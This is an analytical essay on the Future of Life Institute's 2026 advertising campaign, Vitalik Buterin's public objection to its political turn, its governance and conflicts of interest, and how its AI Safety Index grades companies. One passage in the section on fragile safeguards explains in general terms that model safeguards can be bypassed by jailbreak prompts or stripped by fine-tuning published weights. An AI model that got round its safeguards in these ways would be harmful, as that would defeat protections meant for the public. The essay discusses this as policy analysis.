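- 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

The press release does not include the exact questions or the number of people surveyed, and refers readers to a separate page for the full results. The wording could matter a great deal. Nolan reports the 64% as support for waiting until superintelligence is "provably safe", a much stricter condition than agreement among scientists. Many people have never thought about superintelligence, so their answers may also depend on how the pollster explained it.

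Tegmark overstated the results when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%. The remaining 95% would include people who wanted companies to build superintelligence quickly under some rules, and people who had no opinion. The 64%, still a clear majority, is a better measure of support for FLI's position.

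The poll is also part of FLI's argument, since public support is one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition. FLI wrote the statement, released the poll and used the results to show that the public had not consented. A poll by an organisation with no stake in the answer would be more convincing, though FLI's involvement does not make the results wrong. For the Protect What's Human campaign, FLI claimed that large majorities in all five states strongly supported regulating AI, but its announcement included no figures.

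### Effects up to the November midterms

There seems to be no public test of whether Protect What's Human changed anyone's views. FLI could have run one fairly cheaply by having a polling company show the films to a random half of a large group, show the other half something unrelated, and compare the two halves' answers a week later. It could also have compared opinion in the five states where it advertised with opinion in similar states where it did not.

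If FLI's poll is right, however, nearly three quarters of Americans already wanted regulation, so the films had little room to increase support for it. The campaign could still matter if it made voters care more about AI or persuaded legislators that they did. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the public had "to demand change from the government". The best evidence of success would therefore be more calls and letters to legislators. Charity law makes it difficult for FLI to organise these, since a large advertising campaign that asked for calls about a particular bill would quickly exceed its limit on grassroots lobbying.

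FLI won one early ally in March 2026, when Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The advertisements probably don't explain this, since Florida was not among the campaign's first five states and the partnership came only a month after its launch. The partnership suggests that FLI's emphasis on families appeals to some Republicans, even though the Trump administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

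In July FLI published policy papers on child safety and on companies' liability for catastrophic harm. The papers made its general demand for regulation more specific, but they also made it easier for future advertisements to count as lobbying, because a specific proposal can count as legislation before anyone introduces it as a bill.

There appears to be no public evidence linking the advertisements to a new law or an election result in the five states. After the midterms, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed Protect What's Human among its recent projects.

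## The donor's objection to political campaigning

On 13 March 2026, a month after FLI launched its advertising campaign, Vitalik Buterin published a long post on X about his gift and what FLI had done with it. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he wanted to "make clear the record" after seeing many posts that mentioned the money and connected him to FLI's policy work. He criticised FLI's turn to politics as a departure from his intent as a donor, but he wished FLI well and did not accuse it of breaking an agreement.

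### Conditions, hopes and expectations

Donor intent is the purpose a giver had in mind for a gift, whether or not the giver made it binding. How much it obliges the recipient depends on how the giver expressed it. If a woman gives a museum $1 million and the museum spends it on television advertising, whether the museum has failed an obligation to her depends on what she said the money was for and how she said it.

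- If the gift agreement required the museum to buy paintings, she had set a binding condition, and a court could enforce it.
- If she only wrote that she would love to see more paintings, she had stated a hope. The museum could legally ignore it, but should have a good reason.
- If she wrote nothing, but gave the money after the director showed her plans for a new gallery, she had an expectation. It normally has no legal force. Still, the museum raised the expectation to get her money, so it owes her at least an explanation.

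Buterin set no binding condition on the gift, which FLI calls "unconditional". He came closest to stating a hope for it in a May 2021 note, in which he promised the remaining coins to a charity working to prevent large-scale loss of life. A charity that campaigns on AI fits that description for anyone who thinks AI could kill a great many people.

His complaint is based on what he expected FLI to do with the gift. Before he gave the coins, FLI showed him what he calls a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, together with work on peace and on helping people find out what is true. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes this part of his post at length. His description appears to be the only public account of the roadmap, so outsiders can't tell how much political work it allowed for.

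The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states on its finances page that Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions, and that no donor influences its positions except Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the board. This is its general answer to any donor who dislikes its positions. FLI also says the gift helps to guarantee its independence, which would mean little if it did not include independence from Buterin. Buterin agrees that he has no role, and he wrote the post partly to make that clear.

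### The argument in the post and FLI's reasons

Buterin's case against FLI's present strategy has five premises:

1. FLI has made cultural and political action its primary method, which is "quite different from the original approach".
2. Large-scale political action with big pools of money can easily cause a backlash, or solve a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that.
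3. People can get around safeguards built into AI models and into biosynthesis machines, which make genetic material to order.
4. Governments that restrict a dangerous technology usually exempt their national security agencies, which are often a source of the danger. He gives leaks from government laboratories as an example.
5. It is better to develop defensive technology and publish the designs, because this protects everyone without putting anyone in charge.

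FLI's reasons for the change are known mostly from Buterin's summary, since FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about the post. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, FLI told him that the situation had changed since 2021. It said that AGI was getting close and that it wanted to counter the lobbying of large AI companies, which had a great deal of money for it.

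Anthony Aguirre's public warnings support the same conclusion. He told Cardinal & Pine that society has only "a year or two" to get a grip on AI. If so, a research programme that takes five years to produce results would finish too late.

### Did FLI change course?

FLI campaigned in public long before it received the coins, most visibly with *Slaughterbots*, and anyone could have seen this on its website in 2021.

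But the earlier campaigning was a small part of FLI's work. The expected cost of its two communications staff in 2016 was about 6% of its spending that year, and its main programme was the research grants that Elon Musk funded. Buterin also claims only that politics became FLI's *primary* method, which is compatible with some earlier campaigning.

FLI's accounts partly support this claim. Grants to other charities made up 49% of spending in 2024 and 58% in 2025, more than four times the share for media and outreach. These figures make FLI look more like a grantmaker than a campaign. But some grants paid for other organisations' media work, part of the staff's time goes to policy and publicity, and the figures predate the 2026 advertising campaign.

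The Future of Life Institute's home page in December 2026 fits Buterin's description better. It still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas, but all four of the recent projects in its menu are about AI:

- the Pro-Human Assembly
- an index that grades AI companies on safety
- the Pro-Human AI Declaration
- the Protect What's Human advertisements

FLI files three of the four under communications.

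FLI's budget before the gift was so small that the gift allowed nearly all of its work to grow, so its spending on other programmes has not necessarily fallen. Verity fits the roadmap's aim of helping people find the truth, and the grants that FLI and Lightcone made to the foundation behind it exceed the roughly $9.6 million that FLI spent on its own media and marketing from 2021 to 2025.

The other programmes now probably get a smaller share of FLI's attention, and perhaps of its budget. The accounts don't show whether this is so, because they sort spending by type, such as grants or salaries, rather than by the danger it addresses. Buterin is right about the direction of the change, though FLI expanded an existing activity rather than starting a new one.

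### Big money and backlash

FLI's point about the companies' money is easy to support. According to White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, crypto and AI companies spent more than $400 million on the 2026 elections. Protect What's Human could cost up to $8 million, or 2% of that. The comparison is rough because White's figure includes crypto companies, many of which have little interest in AI law.

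Malwa describes FLI as "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in ways that make Buterin uncomfortable. That figure is too high, since FLI spent about $80 million in total from 2023 to 2025. Lightcone holds a large pool of money that backs FLI, but FLI has spent only a small part of it on persuading the public.

Buterin could reply that his second premise is about the effects of political money, and that a campaign can lead to a bad law even if it doesn't outspend its opponents. But the companies' spending is also large-scale political action with big money pools, so the premise applies to them at least as much. If FLI withdrew, the companies would still lobby, with less opposition. Buterin would have to show that adding FLI's money leads to a worse outcome than the companies' money alone, and the published extracts from his post contain no such argument.

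There is no good evidence so far that FLI's advertisements have caused a backlash. FLI has tried to avoid one by recruiting supporters from across the political spectrum. Buterin was "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration because it brings together conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and people in America, Europe and China. He also praised FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power. He therefore seems to worry about persuasion that leads to restrictions controlled by a few people, rather than about public persuasion in general.

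### Fragile safeguards and defensive technology

Buterin uses biosafety to show how this could happen. He says FLI's main approach is to put guards into AI models and biosynthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get past a model's guards with a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, or remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

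Fine-tuning is easiest when a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who relies entirely on guards therefore has a reason to ban open models. Buterin fears that once only closed models are legal, the next step is to help "one good-guy AI company" dominate the world and keep everyone else behind. He warns that such approaches "VERY EASILY backfire" because they make the rest of the world an enemy.

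The first step is convincing, because a safeguard that stops 99% of people who want to make a pathogen may still fail, since one success could start a pandemic. This is a reason to have other defences, but hardly a reason to remove the safeguard.

The last step does not describe FLI, because its Statement on Superintelligence would apply to every company, including those with the best reputations for safety. But the prohibition would still need inspectors, and the statement does not specify who would enforce it or whether armies and intelligence agencies would have to obey. This makes Buterin's fourth premise a serious problem for FLI, since a ban that exempted the military would leave some of the most dangerous projects running in secret.

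Buterin's alternative, which he calls d/acc (defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) lists air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure computer hardware among his priorities. He had recently allocated about $40 million (close to FLI's total spending in 2025) to such work, much of it for hardware.

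Clean air protects people from a new virus whether it came from a terrorist, a government laboratory or a bat, and it works without anyone having to obey a rule. It would do much less against a superintelligent system that could look for a weakness in every defence. Buterin's examples mostly deal with misuse and accidents, whereas FLI most fears that people will lose control of AI altogether.

His earlier writing also leaves room for politics. Buterin (2023) argued in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that people have to choose the right direction because the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to it. He thanked Tallinn, among others, for comments on the essay, so at least one FLI board member knew his views by then. In January 2025 he went further, proposing legal liability, pause buttons and international control for advanced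 AI, according to BeInCrypto. Most of these proposals would require persuading governments to adopt them.

### If the coins had fetched $15 million

If FLI had raised $15 million from the coins, which was within the range Buterin expected, the money would have covered 32 years of spending at the 2020 rate but only about four months at the 2025 rate. The advertising campaign, at its maximum cost, would have used more than half of it.

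| Buterin's objection | With a gift of $15 million |
|---|---|
| FLI moved away from its roadmap. | It remains. FLI could have made the same turn with less money. |
| Big pools of money make political action dangerous. | It mostly disappears, because FLI would not have had a big pool. |
| People can get around safeguards. | It remains. Whether a safeguard works does not depend on FLI's budget. |
| Security agencies escape the rules. | It remains, for the same reason. |
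| Defensive technology is a better use of the money. | It remains, but with much less money at stake. |
| People link Buterin to FLI's policies. | It probably fades, since a gift of this size would attract less attention. |

FLI might well have turned to politics even without Buterin's gift. AGI would have seemed just as close, and the 2023 letter on pausing AI development, FLI's most famous political act, cost very little. Buterin would then have disagreed with a small charity in much the same way, but he might not have written about it.

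A donor who gives $15 million to a charity that spends half a million a year may not bother to set conditions. The same donor giving $500 million might require that a certain share go to biosafety, or might divide the money among ten charities. FLI therefore has some moral reason to give Buterin's expectations more weight than if he had knowingly given the full amount without conditions.

This reason is not very strong, though. The market price of the coins was public, so Buterin knew that the gift could be enormous, even if he thought it unlikely. He could have added one sentence about what should happen to anything above $25 million.

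### His later writing on AI governance

Buterin returned to the "good-guy company" in November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is being reckless with a world-ending technology should resign at once and explain why to the media and governments.

Alexander opposes SURA and wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the most responsible companies build very powerful AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. In EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin objects that Plan C works only if developers can align such a system with human wishes and separate what it can do from what makes it safe, and if the leader stays in control during a frantic race. He also argues that if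 several companies adopted the plan at once, each would see the others as a threat, and they would race each other in the name of safety.

Buterin and FLI are close on this question. Ten days before his essay, FLI had supported the MisAnthropic statement against a company with that kind of reputation for safety. Buterin also treats resigning and speaking out as a reasonable option, alongside leaving quietly or moving to work that only benefits society. He therefore accepts that people may take a warning about AI directly to the public and to governments. But an employee who talks to a journalist does not have Lightcone's reserve to spend, so Buterin could consistently welcome the employee and still distrust the advertising campaign.

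FLI and Buterin still differ over what should replace the race. FLI wants its conditional prohibition on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes his alternative, which combines public access to models, widely shared defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all.

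That last idea would require governments to cooperate closely, so Buterin's approach also depends on political action. His sympathy for open weights is harder to reconcile with FLI's position. Once a company has published a model, nobody can recall every copy, even if governments later ban it. Buterin considers this risk worth taking with at least some models, because the alternative leaves most of the world dependent on a few companies. He holds these views with only "medium confidence", and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

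## One organisation as funder, producer and advocate

FLI kept campaigning after Buterin objected in public, so its largest donor evidently does not control it. But the same organisation pays journalists and video makers, produces its own material, campaigns for laws, and grades the companies that those laws would restrict. People are independent of someone who cannot reward or punish them for their conclusions. For FLI, this leads to four questions:

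- Can donors decide FLI's positions?
- Do the people who run FLI have money or jobs at stake in the AI industry?
- Can FLI judge AI companies fairly while it campaigns against them?
- Can the creators FLI funds disagree with it?

### Donors

Buterin has no say in FLI's decisions and cannot take his money back. Nearly all of FLI's income now comes from the Lightcone Foundation, whose whole board in 2022 consisted of FLI directors. Most charities have to win over donors every year and may lose them after a bad decision, but FLI's directors mainly have to persuade one another. This protects the directors from pressure but also removes a common check on charities.

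Jaan Tallinn is both a donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and one of its five directors. FLI stated on an earlier version of its finances page that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". It now says on that page that he has donated in the past and takes part in decisions as a director. The board's role also sounds smaller now, though FLI may have changed only the description. FLI used to describe the board as deciding policy positions together with staff, but now says that the staff develop them and the board makes sure they fit the mission.

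In November 2023, Tallinn said on a podcast that safety research was "not going to be there in time". Bordelon quotes him as saying he planned to focus on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists. FLI has since moved in the same direction. He may have influenced this, but Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have publicly argued for much the same thing, so FLI might have done so without him.

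### Ties to the AI industry

FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build AGI, but two of its five directors have, or have had, a personal stake in companies that it wants to stop from building superintelligence. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and DeepMind, according to Bordelon. The article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* adds that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. Viktoriya Krakovna works for Google DeepMind.

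If Tallinn still owns Anthropic shares, he gains when Anthropic does well, and he could want FLI to treat the company leniently or seek rules that hurt its rivals more. FLI's conduct gives little support to this suspicion. It backed the MisAnthropic statement just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and its proposed prohibition would apply to Anthropic too. In Brussels, Google and Microsoft lost arguments to FLI over the EU's AI Act, according to NEWS.am's summary of Politico's reporting.

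A policy can also help large companies without anyone intending it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who criticised the pause letter), told Bordelon that licences and limits on open models could protect the leading companies from startups. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies avoid regulation by talking about future dangers.

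Whether FLI helps these companies depends on which rule it asks for. FLI has called for licences, which would probably favour large companies if the fixed costs were high. A prohibition on superintelligence would hurt the largest companies most, because they are the ones trying to build it.

### What the conflict-of-interest policy requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) applies to directors, officers, committee members and staff. For a director with a possible conflict, it sets out these steps:

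1. The director tells the board and gives it the relevant facts. If the director does not, a colleague who knows should.
2. The director can argue about whether there is a conflict, but must then leave while the others discuss the question and vote.
3. If the others find a conflict, the director may give them information about the transaction and must then leave again.
4. The remaining directors consider whether the transaction serves FLI, is fair, and is the best FLI could get with reasonable effort.
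5. The secretary or a deputy records who disclosed an interest, who was present and how the vote went.

Directors also sign a yearly statement listing their positions at organisations FLI deals with and any transactions that might cause a conflict of interest. The policy does not require FLI to publish these statements.

FLI's conflict-of-interest policy counts even the appearance of a competing interest as a potential conflict. Under this rule, Tegmark would probably have had to tell the board about his brother's ties to Nya Dagbladet before FLI considered that grant. FLI adopted the policy 13 months after its public statement on the case.

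The policy has two exceptions that matter for a group of related charities. A director who also sits on the board of another nonprofit does not have a conflict merely because both organisations seek money from the same funders. Holding a position at an organisation that develops a project with FLI is not automatically a conflict either.

These rules work best for contracts and salaries. If FLI's board discussed whether to support a public attack on Anthropic, a director who owned Anthropic shares would have to disclose them and, like everyone under the policy, put FLI's interests first in all decisions. But the tests in step 4 hardly make sense here, because FLI is not buying anything. The policy also gives no specific guidance for when FLI grades a director's employer, as it does with Google DeepMind.

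### Payments to directors and overlapping boards

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid one director $333,185 in consulting fees and another $470,826 as an employee. Together the payments came to $804,011, or 1.7% of FLI's spending. FLI reports both in its audited accounts as being for "various services" and names neither director. The employee is probably Aguirre, since he is chief executive. FLI's Form 990 for 2025 should identify both, because charities have to list their directors' pay there.

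Charities may pay directors for work. Under FLI's policy, anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI, directly or indirectly, cannot help set directors' pay. The other directors must compare the pay with that at similar organisations and record their reasons. With two paid directors, at most three are left to do this. Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark are married, so if one of them were the consultant, the other would presumably be excluded too. That would leave two directors, who both founded FLI with the people whose pay they were setting.

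The overlap between boards causes a similar problem. If everyone who sat on Lightcone's 2022 board had to leave FLI's meetings about Lightcone, Krakovna would decide alone. This may not matter much for transfers between the two charities, since no director gains personally from them. The grants to the Improve the News Foundation are more of a concern, because Tegmark runs that foundation and wants it to succeed. There is no public record of whether he left the room when FLI approved its grants.

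Adding two or three directors with no ties to the founders, the related charities or the AI companies would largely solve these problems.

### How the AI Safety Index works

FLI publishes grades for AI companies twice a year. The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. FLI and an outside panel divide the work.

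1. FLI chooses the companies and the indicators.
2. FLI's staff collect public evidence and send each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026.
3. The staff arrange the evidence in grading sheets and send them to seven outside experts.
4. Each expert gives the companies letter grades in the areas that match their expertise. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.
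5. The grades in each area become an average, and the average of the six areas is the company's overall score.

The 2026 panel consisted of six academics (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng) and Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

FLI converts the scores to letters on the US grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0. It appears to round down. The last column below shows the letter closest to each score.

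| Company | Score | FLI's letter | Closest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding down lowers the grades of six companies and produces three failures instead of one, though it is a legitimate choice and does not change the ranking. The letter grades get most of the attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reported the C+ and the three failing grades but not the scores behind them.

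### Can FLI grade companies it campaigns against?

In a two-page summary of the results, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls the Index "impartial" and says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". An impartial report can create such pressure, but a grader that also campaigns against the companies it grades has to do more to convince readers that it is impartial. When FLI released the July grades, Tegmark said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

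Using outside graders is a serious safeguard, and FLI publishes all the evidence it gives them, but it also chooses them. FLI says it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) announces that FLI recommended a $250,000 grant for Revanur's organisation, Encode, which was also its partner in the campaign against deepfakes. Revanur's biography in the Index mentions neither the grant nor the partnership. Another grader, Russell, appeared in *Slaughterbots*, which FLI paid for, and signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence.

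Axios points out that several of the graders share FLI's serious concerns about advanced AI. Their grades therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the danger exists. Sharing those concerns doesn't by itself make the grades wrong, since people who study a danger are often worried about it.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company has endorsed FLI's own Statement on Superintelligence and whether it answered FLI's survey. If a grader gave every indicator equal weight, endorsing the statement would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed the statement, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. A company can have good safety practices and still disagree with FLI about prohibiting superintelligence, so FLI should drop the endorsement indicator.

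Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. At least one indicator does penalise such developers, because it measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which is hardly possible once a model's weights are published. Whether the low grade is unfair depends on how dangerous open weights are, which Buterin and FLI also disagree about.

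Tallinn is also indirectly connected to the Index, whose indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The SaferAI connection probably doesn't explain why Anthropic came first in the Index, because FLI's panel did the grading and Anthropic also led in four of the other five areas.

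FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one expert was unusually harsh or generous. If four experts graded an area and one lowered a company's grade by a full letter, the company's average in that area would fall by 0.25 points. FLI could publish the grades without names, or show how the results change when it leaves out each expert in turn.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that more than half of them took part, compared with almost none at first. Their participation suggests that they think the survey is worth answering, but not that they consider the Index fair. xAI had answered before but did not in 2026.

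### One film made in three ways

The fourth question is about the people FLI pays. FLI could, for example, produce a ten-minute film about an AI company that ignores a warning from its safety team, commission the film from a studio, or give a grant to a filmmaker who proposed it.

| | FLI produces it | FLI commissions it | A grantee makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it could defend the company | Only if FLI agreed | Only if FLI agreed | Yes, but the filmmaker might not get another grant |
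| What viewers need to know | FLI made it | FLI paid for it and approved it | FLI paid for it, and whether FLI saw it first |

The three versions differ only in how much freedom the filmmaker has; FLI's directors, donor and opinion of AI companies are the same in each. Because FLI chose the filmmaker, a grantee's film can reflect FLI's views even if FLI does not control it. Creators funded by FLI's accelerator have to disclose the money, but viewers cannot tell from this alone how much control FLI had.

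FLI can favour a position by choosing which projects to fund, even if it doesn't control the work. Its *2025 Grants* page lists support for "Unmasking AI", an initiative on the threats AI poses to society and on how Big Tech deals with governments. FLI disclaims control over the work, but the project's stated goals include raising public awareness and influencing AI regulation, so FLI knew roughly which side the result would take.

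### The critics' argument about money

Some critics think that groups like FLI have created much of the public's fear of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports the argument as David Sacks made it when he was President Trump's AI and crypto czar. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology and has mapped the organisations concerned with extreme AI risk. Their argument has four premises:

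1. A few rich people supply much of the money. Weiss-Blatt names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, along with Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and puts their total at more than $1 billion.
2. The donors and the groups they fund share beliefs, mostly those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time.
3. The money goes to hundreds of organisations that appear to be separate.
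4. The public and politicians therefore mistake the opinion of a small network for widespread concern.

Weiss-Blatt concludes that this movement is "top down", not grassroots. Sacks goes further and blames "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. Melanie Mitchell worries more narrowly that these groups influence officials who don't understand the technology well.

There is good evidence that the AI safety field is top-down. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff call it an elite-led project, unlike the mass movements for the climate and animal welfare. They also discuss other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Campos founded SaferAI, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the field.

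The organisations work together. The Logic (2023) reports that Tegmark emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, two months after Brena signed FLI's pause letter. The email was an "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", probably by signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which came out that month. If so, the letter and the statement drew partly on the same network and were not entirely separate signs of alarm.

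FLI fits the first premise well, since nearly all its money came from one man, Buterin. It fits the second less well, because Buterin opposes its political campaigning, as CryptoPotato reported, and it gets little from Moskovitz, the donor at the centre of most such maps. His organisation, Open Philanthropy, lists no grants to FLI after 2020.

### Transfers are not spending

Maps of this kind can overstate how much money is involved. If a charity gives $10 to a related foundation, the foundation gives it back, and the charity then gives it to a filmmaker, the three grants add up to $30, but the filmmaker has received only $10.

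FLI's money has moved in much the same way. The table uses the amounts that FLI and Lightcone have reported.

| Movement of money | $ million |
|---|---|
| FLI to Lightcone, 2022 and 2023 | 169.1 |
| Lightcone to FLI, 2023 to 2025 | 70.5 |
| FLI to other charities, 2023 to 2025 | 36.7 |
| Sum of all three | 276.3 |

FLI's grants over the three years add up to $276.3 million, but at most $36.7 million of that reached other charities, some of which are also related to FLI. FLI spent about the same amount on its own work and administration in those years.

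Roytburg does not break down Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion total, but it seems to leave out much of Buterin's gift, because Weiss-Blatt calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. If the total is only a little over $1 billion, counting the gift at its book value of about $665 million would make Buterin the largest.

A later report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, has a similar problem. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the report's claim that the network around Moskovitz has spent $5.9 billion. The report traces only $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, including FLI. Most of the $5.9 billion presumably paid for other things.

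### Replies to the critics

FLI usually replies that its opponents have more money. Its spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that FLI's "modest efforts" were tiny compared with Big Tech's spending against regulation. The political fund Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, about 13 times what FLI spent on its own media and marketing from 2021 to 2025.

This reply has become weaker. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 Leading the Future had gone a whole quarter without new donations, and that political funds favouring AI safety had become a major force in the midterms. They write for Transformer, whose publisher has received money from FLI. The reply also misses part of the objection, because its opponents' larger budgets would not excuse FLI if it hid its role in a campaign.

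A better reply is that money does not explain public opinion. Sacks's main evidence is a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their governments, media and economies, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of donations. FLI's media and marketing budget for 2021 to 2025 comes to about four cents per American adult. Other groups spent more, but Sacks would still need to show that people who saw their campaigns became more worried than those who did not.

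People also tend to worry about different things than the donors do. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. This fits the Seismic Foundation research that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and suggests that any propaganda about extinction the donors may have paid for did not work very well.

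Public attention to extinction rose sharply in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, trace the rise to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to the heads of AI companies who then called for a slowdown. Both work for the Center for AI Safety, which has its own interest in the subject. An advertising campaign was not the immediate cause, though years of campaigning may have made people readier to listen to Coxon.

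The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can also answer the charge of secrecy by pointing to its home page, which names its main campaigns. But someone who signs Ekō's petition or watches a television drama shaped by the AI Narrative Project may never learn that FLI was involved.

Adelstein's last point is that rich people's belief in a danger is no evidence against it, so even a complete map of the donors could not show whether AI is dangerous. This is right, but it does not rebut the fourth premise, which is about how many people reached the same conclusion independently. For example, a politician who hears from ten groups should know if one donor funds all ten.

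### Safeguards from other fields

Other charities also combine these roles. The American Cancer Society funds research and campaigns against tobacco, though it does much of its lobbying through a separate organisation. Greenpeace ranked electronics companies on their environmental record while campaigning for them to remove toxic chemicals from their products, so readers could easily recognise the ranking as a campaigner's judgement. FLI describes its Index as impartial, so it is reasonable to compare it with the stricter rules for independent evaluators.

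Medical journals normally require authors to disclose who funded a study and what financial interests they have. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* applies the same standard to Tallinn and SaferAI. If an early investor in a drug company funded the institute that evaluated its drug, the institute would have to disclose the investor's role even if the evaluation were harsh.

| Objection | Safeguard that would answer it | Present position |
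|---|---|---|
| A director's investments or job could affect FLI's campaigns. | A public register of directors' interests, and a rule on when they must step aside | Directors disclose their interests to the board. |
| Directors set one another's pay and fund one another's projects. | Several directors with no ties to the founders or related charities | The five founders are still the whole board. |
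| FLI chooses who grades the companies it opposes. | An outside body that selects the panel and the indicators | FLI selects both. |
| A grader's organisation has received FLI money. | A note beside the grader's name, or a different grader | The Index does not mention the grant. |
| Funded creators could be delivering FLI's message. | A published contract that gives FLI no right of approval, and disclosure within the work itself | Accelerator creators must disclose the funding in a way that suits their platform. |
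| One funder could look like many independent voices. | One public list of all media grants, including those from Lightcone and the donor-advised fund | FLI publishes many of its grants, but not all in one place. |

FLI could make most of these changes easily. The hardest objection to answer is that the people FLI chooses already agree with it, because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't address a shared belief. For the Index, FLI could give the same grading sheets to a second panel, made up of experts who doubt that AI threatens human survival, and publish both sets of grades.
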